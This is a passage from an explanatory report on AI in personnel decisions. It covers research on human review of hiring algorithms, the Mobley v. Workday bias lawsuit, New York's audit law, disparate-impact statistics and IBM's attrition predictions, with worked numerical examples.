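| Recruiter skips the recommendations and searches | 0.81 |
| Recruiter checks the recommendations, then searches | 0.85 |

Recruiters decided when to check the recommendations, partly based on how difficult the vacancy seemed. The small gap between the last two rows may therefore reflect different kinds of vacancies, so it is safer to compare candidates within the same vacancies. Where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.71 for its top candidates alone, 0.79 for the candidates they contacted from it, and 0.88 for those they then found by searching. These recruiters therefore reduced the tool's bias, but the study doesn't show whether they chose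 better candidates. Jobindex does not know who got the jobs, and the comparison covers everyone with an available CV, qualified or not.

Several differences could explain why the Jobindex recruiters did better than the participants in the American experiment. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender, which makes it harder for recruiters to act on a preference. Its recruiters saw an average of 106 CVs per vacancy, while the American participants saw five in four minutes. They could also look beyond the tool's list. This matters when designing any review, because a manager who sees only a shortlist cannot consider anyone the tool left off it.

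### Showing the tool's reasoning

A common proposal is to give managers explanations of a tool's recommendations so that they can spot faulty ones. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 online participants who acted as hiring managers. In each of 40 rounds, participants predicted whether a company would hire a candidate. The tool, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the candidate's ratings for education and experience. Participants saw the same two ratings in the first 20 rounds. In the last 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which had more weight than either of the others in the formula for the correct answer.

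The participants therefore had valuable private information, and the researchers told them that the tool lacked it. They made a decision on their own, saw the recommendation and then made a final decision, earning 7.5 cents each time they were right. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a brief version of the tool's reasoning, and a third saw the recommendation with an extensive version.

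| | No reasoning shown | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool in the last 20 rounds | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy between the first and last 20 rounds | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

The rating for personality fit helped everyone, but it helped less when participants could read the tool's reasoning. That reasoning covered only education and experience, so it could make a recommendation look well founded without mentioning the fact that mattered most. In the dialysis example, an attendance tool could describe three late arrivals accurately, and the manager might hesitate to overrule it.

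The effect is modest, at two or three points. Part of it may come from a better start, because the reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds, when participants knew no more than the tool did. Explanations may therefore be harmless or useful when a manager has nothing to add. Telling a manager that the tool lacks her private information is not enough, since everyone in this experiment knew that.

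### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Requiring human review may do harm if reviewers often fail to catch a tool's mistakes. Ben Green made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 such policies. Governments let agencies use risky tools on condition that a person oversees them, but people generally can't do the oversight these policies require. The requirement makes a flawed tool look acceptable without fixing it, and when the tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green would make agencies justify using the tool, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then get public approval before adopting the tool.

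Green wrote about governments, but the argument applies easily to employers. Suppose a company's screening tool ranks people with employment gaps too low. A recruiter with 200 applications to finish by lunch approves the ranking. When a rejected applicant complains, the company replies that a recruiter made the decision. The recruiter is now responsible for a fault she had no realistic chance of noticing, and the company has less reason to look for it.

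Walter (2023) came to a similar conclusion in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI. He argued that people should monitor AI only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The Act recognises part of the problem by explicitly mentioning automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. But a manager on guard against automation bias may override the tool more often, which Dell'Acqua's recruiters already did too much.

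One reply to Green is that reviewers don't always fail. The Jobindex recruiters made the tool's selections less skewed without special training. This weakens any general claim that people can't oversee such tools, but an employer can't rely on it without checking whether its own reviewers resemble those at Jobindex.

Another reply is that the failures come from badly designed oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that poorly arranged oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. They propose assigning oversight deliberately and at several levels. One person corrects individual outputs, another watches the system's results over time and can have it redesigned, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe. Like Green, they place much of the responsibility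 on the institution, but Green is stricter about timing, since he wants the evidence before anyone uses the tool.

Human review can also be defended on grounds other than catching errors. *Better Together*, an article on the AI Act, connects oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with non-discrimination. An employee facing dismissal may want to explain himself to someone who can change the outcome, even if that person is wrong as often as the tool. Counting the errors that review catches leaves out this benefit. However, he gains little if that person has no time to listen or no power to act, the situation Green warns about.

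Green's argument is strongest against an employer that cites a human reviewer as proof that its tool is safe. It doesn't justify removing the reviewer and keeping the tool, because the tool would still have its flaws and there would be one fewer person who might notice them.

### What managers need in order to control a tool

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work by Sterz and others that sets four conditions for an effective overseer. They must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own conduct (an exhausted reviewer is not) and want to do the job properly. Oversight probably cannot work without these conditions, but the evidence on how to achieve them is uneven.

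Authority is the most basic requirement, because c is zero if a manager can't change the outcome, however many errors she notices. The experiments provide little evidence on this, since all their participants were free to override. But formal permission may not be enough. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends guidelines for this and a way for managers to record their reasons, but the experiment didn't test either measure.

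The evidence that training helps is weaker than its popularity suggests. In the American study, some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations by how quickly people sort words and pictures. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that this reduced bias by 13%. In the study's paper, the test appeared to affect choices differently for high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. These results justify a larger trial but are too weak for an employer to rely on.

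Training managers on the specific tool seems more useful, but it has to cover more than the tool's average accuracy. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew the average accuracy and had eight practice applications with the tool, and they still overrode it too often. A manager would learn more from examples of the tool's mistakes, such as military job titles that it fails to recognise. She could then concentrate on applicants likely to be affected by such mistakes and accept the tool's results for most of the others.

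The evidence is inconclusive on whether it helps to judge an applicant before seeing the tool's score. Chen and colleagues had all their participants do this, and those who saw the tool's reasoning still relied on the tool too much. Without a comparison group that skipped the first judgement, the experiment can't show whether the practice helps. But if the employer keeps a record of the manager's first judgement, the tool's output and the final decision, it can later estimate how often the tool changed the manager's mind for the better.

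None of these studies varied how much time reviewers had, so the case for more time rests mostly on how much a person can physically check. In workshops by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. At a more reasonable two minutes each, 1,000 applications would take a recruiter about 33 hours. Few employers will pay for that, so reviewing fewer cases properly is usually the realistic option.

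Feedback is harder to provide in hiring than in most work. The professionals in the European study complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the tool's, had been right. A recruiter may wait months to find out how a hire has done. An employer can get quicker answers by planting test cases, such as an application from an unlicensed nurse that the tool has passed. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch estimates c, and the share of known correct outputs that they reverse estimates r.

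Such tests can reveal mistakes that reviewers make on their own. In the American experiment, participants picked the plainly unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, although the tool never recommended him. But planted errors tend to be more obvious than real ones, so they will make reviewers look better at catching mistakes than they are. An employer would also need about 2,000 known correct cases to tell reliably whether reviewers reverse 3% of correct outputs or only the 2.1% that the earlier example allows, so it would have to pool the results of many reviewers.

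Audits of the whole system have the best support, at least for finding bias. Moderate bias in the American experiment and the gap between women and men at Jobindex are both visible only in totals. The audit should cover final decisions as well as the tool's output, because managers can add to the tool's bias or reduce it. Counting at each stage also helps locate the problem. When Jobindex recruiters used the recommendations, the ratio for women was 0.73 among the candidates they saw, 0.78 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. Most of the imbalance was therefore already in the search results and recommendations, and correcting the recruiters would not have removed it.

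An audit comes too late for applicants the company has already rejected, unless someone reopens their cases. A recruiter who sees that the tool favours men can correct her own shortlist, but somebody else usually holds the contract with the vendor. Unless that person receives the audit and can have the tool changed or withdrawn, recruiters will have to correct the same bias again in the next vacancy.

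## Mobley v. Workday: who answers for a biased screening tool

When a screening tool disadvantages a group of applicants, the employer and the tool's supplier can each blame the other. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in San Francisco, is testing whether a supplier can defend itself by saying that the employer made the decision. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Nobody has yet proved in court that its tools are biased. After almost four years, the rulings mostly concern whom applicants may sue and what they would have to prove.

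### More than a hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. By his account, he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that used Workday's software, and all of them turned him down. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recounts some of these applications in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He sent one at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that, he alleges, required the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there.

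Mobley sued in February 2023, claiming that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He argues that software could infer his race from his attendance at Morehouse and his age from his 1995 graduation, and that the personality tests some employers required disadvantaged people with depression. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so may repeat old biases, which Workday disputes.

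A hundred rejections are hard to interpret. The plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's recruiting system handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had that chance of success, independently of the others, the probability of 100 rejections would be about 1 in 2,700. With a 2% chance each time, it would be about 1 in 8. The applications were also not independent, since any weakness in his résumé went to every employer. The rejection after 55 minutes does suggest automation, but an employer's own rule, such as a required licence, could lead to a rejection just as quickly.

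### The supplier as the employer's agent

Federal discrimination laws apply to employers, and Workday argued that a software vendor is not an employer. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. This applies whether the vendor uses staff or software to do it.

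Lin compared Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what the tool did. Lin reasoned that without agent liability, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination in that example. Her ruling adds the vendor as a possible defendant, and the employer remains responsible for hiring decisions it delegates.

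The ruling came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they amount to a plausible claim. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not alleged that it finds candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because he had alleged no facts showing intent. His claims of adverse impact, which lawyers usually call disparate impact, survived. A plaintiff can win such a claim without proving intent.

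### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a much larger group. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, an applicant must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, and that the result was not a recommendation to hire. The AI must also have either sent that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

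One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin wrote that a "low" label could count as a denied recommendation, and left the parties to work out the cutoff.

Judge Lin applied a lenient standard, and the only immediate effect was that other applicants would be notified of the case and could join. More than 15,000 have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify broader classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age group, which would leave its members to sue individually. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

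| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a supplier be liable as an employer's agent? | Yes, if employers delegated a hiring function to it |
| Did employers delegate hiring to Workday? | Alleged and disputed |
| Can job applicants sue over the adverse impact of a tool on older people? | Yes, in this court |
| Can California law apply to applicants in other states? | Yes, if Workday took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters |
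| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Lin dismissed the claim, but Mobley may ask to revive it if evidence emerges |
| Do the tools have an adverse impact? | Undecided |
| Can applicants sue as a group? | Provisionally for age, undecided for the rest |

A higher court could still reverse Lin's ruling on age. HR Dive (2026) reports that two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants bring such claims. Lin disagreed with them in March 2026. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so any reversal would come later.

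### Workday's defence

Workday's main argument is that its customers decide whom to reject. A recruiter who ignores Workday's ratings and reads every application has not delegated much to the company. The plaintiffs challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight, which rate applications against a job, and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer turns them on and configures them. If so, there may be no single practice whose effect anyone can measure across hundreds of employers.

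The argument has limits. Lin has already held that taking part in the decision can be enough, even if the software never rejects anyone by itself. In the experiments on biased recommendations, people who were free to ignore a tool still shifted their choices towards what it recommended.

Workday also argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. According to its filings, the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair objection to treating the rejections themselves as proof. However, people who join a lawsuit about rejections will report them from almost every employer, so their accounts could not reveal a moderate difference in pass rates. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because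 the data did not include it, and offered no opinion on causation. Lin has not ruled on any of these arguments.

Workday says its tools consider only job qualifications, not protected traits (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Even if that is true, the tools could have an adverse impact, because other facts can stand in for a trait, as a graduation year does for age. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, claims that the tools can infer poor health from medical leave or gaps in employment. Lin first dismissed her claim for lack of detail, then let an amended version proceed in June 2026. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, doubts that a screening tool could detect cancer or asthma, but she expects more claims of this kind to succeed on different facts.

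### What a ratio of 0.6 proves

If an employer's screening tool passes 60 of 200 applicants over 40 and 100 of 200 younger applicants, the pass rates are 30% and 50%, a ratio of 0.6. That is below the 0.8 threshold used in the Jobindex comparison. The threshold comes from the four-fifths guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978.

The ratio doesn't account for how many people applied. If the tool had passed three of ten older applicants and five of ten younger ones, the ratio would be the same, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 65% of the time. With 200 in each group, it would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The ratio can also look acceptable when a real gap affects many people. If 48% of older applicants and 50% of younger ones pass, the ratio is 0.96, but with 100,000 applicants in each group the gap is almost certainly real, and about 2,000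 fewer older people pass than would at the younger group's rate.

Even a gap that is clearly not chance may not come from the tool. Suppose the 400 people were applying for two different jobs:

| | Applicants over 40 who passed | Younger applicants who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Finance director | 30 of 150 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Both jobs together | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

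For each job, the tool passes both groups at the same rate. The combined ratio is 0.6 only because most of the older applicants applied for the job that was harder to get. Pooling can also hide bias if the group that a tool marks down tends to apply for jobs that are easier to get. So it matters whether the court compares applicants job by job or all together.

A plaintiff therefore has to show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as necessary for the job, but in race and sex cases the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would work. Age cases are easier to defend because the employer only has to show that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

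The federal government has largely stopped bringing such cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, supported Mobley in 2024. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to move away from claims of this type, and that September the EEOC told its staff to close all investigations of them, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The EEOC also plans to rescind the parts of the 1978 guidelines that interpret the law, and the National Law Review reports that its agenda projected final action for November 2026.

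The Justice Department has gone further. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) describes a June opinion that would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion does not bind courts, but if judges adopted its reasoning, a ratio of 0.6 would do much less to establish liability. For now, applicants can still bring their own suits against employers and suppliers.

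### Why the shortlist looks normal

Suppose a manager at the employer in the example receives ten names drawn evenly from the 160 people who passed. About four will be over 40 and six younger. That mix doesn't look odd, and a neutral tool would produce it if about 38% of the applicants were over 40. Half of them actually were, but she couldn't tell that without information about the people missing from her list.

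Finding the bias requires a record of every applicant, including those the tool screened out. It should contain the job, the applicant's age or a substitute such as graduation year, the tool's output, whether a recruiter saw it, and the result at each stage. An analyst can then compare similarly qualified people who applied for the same job. The analyst can also test the tool more directly by rerunning the same applications with only the graduation year changed. If the scores fall for earlier years, other differences between applicants cannot explain the drop.

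In *Mobley*, no party seems to have both the data and a reason to share it. Workday stores the applicant data, but under its contracts the employers own it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand it over, because Workday had no legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand. Yet some employers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to get the data from Workday, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood).

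Workday has tested its tools for bias, but Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the test data, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning the tests in a fact sheet. A supplier can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias without showing the results to the applicants who are suing it. However, Beeler ordered Workday to produce reports on the makeup of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.

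### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires bias audits before anyone sues. An employer may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

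The auditor calculates the pass rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of them, then divides each rate by the highest one. If the tool gives scores instead of passing or failing people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although it may face an ordinary discrimination claim. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, so a tool could fully comply and still discriminate in the way the 15,000 people in *Mobley* allege.

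The law's definition of a covered tool leaves a bigger gap. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equally weighted factors has no duty to audit, and the employer itself judges whether this is the case. The claim that humans decide is a factual dispute in *Mobley*, which Workday may lose, but in New York the same claim can exempt an employer from the audit.

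For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers that posted neither may have ignored the law or decided that their tools fall outside its definition, and nobody outside an employer can tell which.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation, but a penalty is unlikely if nobody looks for violations. The State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls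 to the city's helpline about the law did not reach the right place.

Some states now deal with responsibility more directly. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, and Colorado has rules for dividing fault between the developer and the deployer.

### What managers and HR staff have to do

An employer first needs to inventory the tools it uses, down to individual features. Workday acquired Spotlight and Fetch when it bought HiredScore in 2024, so an employer that reviewed its Workday contract in 2023 could now have features that nobody there has assessed. The inventory should record who switched on each feature, for which jobs, and what happens to an applicant with a low score.

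HR staff then need to keep records on everyone who applied, including each applicant's score and whether a person looked at the file. An employer that says its recruiters make the decisions will want evidence that they opened the applications they rejected. Bussing advises employers to audit hiring outcomes by protected group and to involve a lawyer to protect the results.

The vendor contract is an employer's best place to secure what the *Mobley* plaintiffs have struggled to get. The employer can ask for applicant-level scores, test results for each group, and notice before the vendor changes a model. It can also agree with the vendor on who pays if applicants sue, though this doesn't remove its own liability to them.

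A person needs to read requests for accommodation and be able to act on them. An applicant whose depression affects his performance on a timed personality test may be entitled to another way of showing that he can do the job. If the software rejects him within the hour, he has no chance to ask, so the invitation to request a change has to come before the test.

Managers who use chatbots on their own undermine all of this. A manager who pastes twelve résumés into ChatGPT and asks for the best three has created a screening tool that is not in any inventory and has not been tested by an auditor. Unless she saves the conversation, the employer cannot later explain why the other nine applicants were rejected. HR can offer an approved alternative and ask managers what they use, preferably without threatening to punish those who answer honestly.

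Whether a manager can be personally liable depends on the law involved, and state laws vary. In *Miller v. Maxwell's*, a 1993 case that Lin discussed in her 2024 order, the federal appeals court for California and other western states held that individual supervisors are not liable under the main federal laws on race, sex and age discrimination. Under those laws, applicants there sue the employer, and now perhaps its supplier.

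Individuals face more legal risk under wage and leave laws than under federal discrimination law. *AI tools are putting HR leaders at personal legal risk* (Dunham, 2026) interviews David Miklas, a Florida employment lawyer, who points out that the federal laws on wages and on family and medical leave define "employer" broadly enough to include some HR staff. For example, an employee could individually sue someone who set up a system to reject requests for intermittent leave automatically, or to treat protected medical absences as grounds for a dismissal warning, even though the software made each decision. Miklas also warns of personal liability for failing to vet a vendor or to notice adverse impact, but *Miller* makes that unlikely for federal discrimination claims in the western states. The person most exposed is therefore probably the one who chose the settings for leave and pay.

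## IBM and the prediction of who will quit

Employers also score people they have already hired. The technology company IBM began using AI in personnel work in 2014, starting with predictions of which employees would resign. In April 2019 its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, said that the predictions were about 95% accurate and had saved $300 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM’s ‘predictive attrition program’ can identify employees about to quit*. She did not give the details needed to interpret either number. Even when a prediction is good, the manager still has to decide how to respond, and that response can make the employee more likely to stay or to leave.

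### What managers received

In *Innovative HR Analytics to Drive Business Results with Higher Impact*, Vanstraelen (2016) described how the system worked when she was an HR director at IBM. Every month it took in data on employees' performance, job roles, promotions, pay and travel time, along with the dates of and reasons for past resignations. Decision trees, which sort people through a series of questions such as how long ago they were promoted, gave each employee a "propensity to leave" score and identified the factors behind it. Managers received an interactive email about their own staff. Possible remedies included a career discussion, a mentor, a promotion or a raise of, for example, $4,000 a year.

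The NZ Herald describes one success from 2019. The software flagged an engineer whose promotions had lagged behind those of three women from her university course. They worked in other parts of IBM, and her manager did not know she was comparing herself with them. IBM gave her more mentoring and harder assignments, and she stayed. She might have stayed anyway, but her manager could hardly have spotted the problem alone.

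IBM did not try this hard to keep everyone. It left low performers out and concentrated on people whose skills were in demand.

### What "95% accurate" could mean

To train such a model, an analyst takes staff records from a past date and marks who resigned over the following year. The software searches for combinations of facts that separate the leavers from the stayers. The analyst then tests it on people who were not in the training data. Leavers are usually a small minority, so a model can score well by predicting that everyone will stay. The 2023 survey *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* describes several versions of a common remedy, which is to add artificial examples of leavers to the training data. The test data still needs the real proportion of leavers, or the results will look too good.

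Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees leave in a year, and a model flags 80% of them but also flags 10% of those who stay.

| | Predict that nobody leaves | Use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers flagged | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Stayers flagged | 0 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| Share of flagged people who leave | – | 80 of 170 (47%) |
| Correct predictions | 90% | 89% |

The model is slightly less accurate than predicting that nobody leaves, but it is far more useful, because a flagged employee is about 20 times as likely to leave as an unflagged one. More than half the flags are still wrong. A manager with 25 people, the upper end at IBM, would see about four flags a year, and two of the four people flagged would leave.

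IBM's predictions covered only six months, which makes high accuracy easier to reach. If 5% of employees quit in that period, predicting that nobody will quit is 95% accurate. IBM's model presumably did better, but the 95% figure doesn't show it. Rometty might also have meant that the model flagged 95% of the people who left, or that 95% of the people it flagged left, which are very different claims. She would not explain "the secret sauce", according to a CNBC report excerpted on the blog pbokelly (2019). IBM had publicly outlined its method by then, but when it cited the 95% figure it did not say how many employees the model had wrongly flagged.

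Accuracy is also hard to measure once managers act on the predictions. If a raise persuades someone to stay, a correct prediction that they would quit looks wrong. An employer can avoid this by testing the model on scores that no manager has seen. It also has to repeat the test, because reasons for quitting change. SHRM made this point about the pandemic, when remote work and work-life balance became more important to many employees.

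Much of the published research on "IBM attrition" uses a dataset of 1,470 fictional employees created by IBM's data scientists. The employees' hourly, daily and monthly pay rates are almost unrelated to one another. In the data, 237 of them leave, so predicting that nobody leaves is 84% accurate. *Proactive Intervention to Downtrend Employee Attrition using Artificial Intelligence Techniques* (2018) cites a model that reached 89% accuracy. In *Enhancing Employee Retention* (2025), Tang, Gu and Kelkar used the dataset to estimate how factors such as overtime and stock options affect resignations. The dataset is fine for practising these methods, but researchers can't use it to learn why real people quit.

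### Whom a raise would keep

The employees most likely to leave are not necessarily the ones an employer can persuade to stay. The figures below are invented, except for the $4,000 raise, which comes from IBM's example.

| Employees | Leave without a raise | Leave with a raise | Cost per departure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner is moving abroad | 80% | 78% | $200,000 |
| Paid below the market rate | 30% | 10% | $20,000 |
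| Settled and fairly paid | 3% | 3% | No departures prevented |

Giving 100 raises in the first group costs $400,000 and keeps two people, while the same money keeps 20 people in the second, underpaid group, even though a ranking by risk would put the first group at the top. Brian Kropp of the advisory firm Gartner told the NZ Herald that hiring a replacement costs about half the person's salary, or $40,000 for someone earning $80,000. The raises are therefore worth paying only in the second group, where they cost $20,000 per person kept, compared with $200,000 in the first.

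A model trained to predict resignations cannot show whether a raise would keep an employee from leaving. *Employee turnover prediction and retention policies design* (2017) used such a model to test retention policies. That is risky because changing an employee's pay in a spreadsheet only shows how the prediction changes, and the employee may respond differently. Choudhury, Allen and Endres, who applied machine learning to turnover data from a large technology company, warn against treating the patterns it finds as a test of cause and effect. An uplift model tries to estimate the effect of a raise directly by comparing similar people who did and did not receive one. Rombaut and Guerry (2020) describe how to build an uplift model from HR data in *The effectiveness of employee retention through an uplift modeling approach*.

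The comparison is most reliable if the employer chooses at random who gets the raise. To reliably detect a fall in departures from 47% to 37% among flagged employees, the employer would need about 380 flagged people who get the raise and 380 who don't. The model above would flag enough people for both groups in a company of roughly 4,500, and IBM had about 350,000 employees.

IBM's savings depend on the same unknown. Vanstraelen put the net benefit of targeted raises at $271 million by June 2015, after costs of about $126 million. CogniPay, a later IBM tool, recommends raises based on performance, market pay and resignations among people with similar skills. In 2019 SHRM reported IBM's estimate that managers acting on CogniPay's advice had halved resignations. IBM's *Foundations of trustworthy AI* later reported that following AI pay recommendations had reduced resignations by one-third.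 Neither account describes a control group, and managers who followed the advice may have differed from those who did not.

SHRM also reports that IBM's savings calculation included workers who "would have likely left". Such workers are easy to overcount. In the example above, 90 of the 170 flagged people stay even if the company does nothing. Crediting the tool with keeping those 90, at $40,000 each, would show savings of $3.6 million even if the intervention had no effect. IBM may have been more careful. Its paper *The business case for AI in HR* acknowledges that nobody can attribute such returns to an application with certainty, and recommends evidence such as control groups.

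### A trial of conversations

Researchers tested how private conversations with managers affected turnover at a spa chain in China with 157 stores and more than 10,000 workers. For six months, managers received a weekly list of employees with whom they had to hold a standard private conversation. Some lists were random, while others focused on employees with more negative emotions, who were more likely to quit. The random lists reduced turnover more.

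This is a reason not to assume that attention helps most where the risk of quitting is highest. The targeted lists relied on emotions rather than a broad set of personnel records, so this is not a direct test of a system like IBM's. The unhappiest workers may have been beyond persuading, or a conversation may have meant more to someone who was still undecided.

Without random assignment, a tool's effects are hard to separate from the effects of managers' choices about when to use it. *Conversation Coach* (2026) studied an AI tool that managers use to practise difficult conversations. Before the conversations took place, the employees whom managers practised for were already 10.9 percentage points less positive about their career growth than their teammates. The researchers then compared employees whose ratings had fallen with similar employees whose managers had not used the tool. They found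 a 4.3-point difference in job satisfaction, but the sample was too small to reliably detect a difference below about 13 points.

### IBM's HR software in 2025 and 2026

IBM's recent accounts focus on a different product, AskHR, an AI agent that answers questions and carries out tasks such as transfers. IBM's *AskHR* reports traffic of more than 16 million messages in 2025. Soon after launching the agent, IBM told all 21,000 first-line managers that they would no longer have a dedicated HR partner. Satisfaction with HR support fell to −35 on a scale from −100 to +100, then recovered to +74 as IBM improved the software and made human experts easier to reach. IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* says the agent contributed to a 40% cut in HR operating costs over four years.

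In 2025 IBM also began piloting a tool that lets managers query staff data in ordinary language. The tool answered 89% of a sample of questions correctly, according to IBM's *Transforming HR People Analytics with Generative Business Intelligence Agents*. None of these accounts mentions resignation predictions, so it is unclear whether managers still receive them.

AI still recommends raises at IBM, but LaMoreaux, the company's HR chief, writes in *The CHRO's guide to AI in HR* that the manager always makes the final decision on the amount. That requires managers who are prepared to disagree with the software. In a survey by IBM (2026), 71% of HR chiefs said the workforce's most essential skill was the ability to supervise, validate and override AI, while only 29% of employees ranked judgement as important.

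### What a manager can do with a flag

Suppose a manager learns that one of her analysts is likely to leave.

She can **ask him** about his workload and what he wants to do next. If the flag is wrong, she has lost half an hour and probably done no harm, provided she didn't begin by telling him that the software flagged him as likely to quit. Half an hour for each of the 170 flagged people comes to 85 hours a year. The Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services has used its predictions this way, according to People Matters' *TCS*. When an employee's spouse is moving to another city, for example, HR helps look for a position there. A raise would do little for that employee, and the company can't know to offer a transfer until someone asks. The account comes from the company and includes no turnover figures, so it doesn't show how well the approach works.

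If the analyst is paid below the market rate, a raise may be justified whether or not he plans to leave. The manager should then check his colleagues' pay too. Giving raises only to people with a high predicted risk of quitting penalises those who can't easily move, such as someone caring for a parent. If more women than men are in that position, the employer may create a pay gap that it will struggle to defend.

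A manager with one promotion to give may pass over the analyst for someone who seems likely to stay. But the analyst may be among the 90 people who were not going to leave, and seeing a colleague promoted instead gives him a reason to look elsewhere, much like the engineer at IBM. If the model counts time since promotion, his score may also rise.

If managers treat all 170 flagged people this way and drive out 18 of the 90 who would have stayed, departures rise from 100 to 118. The model nevertheless looks better, because the share of flagged people who leave rises from 47% to 58% and its accuracy rises from 89% to 91%.

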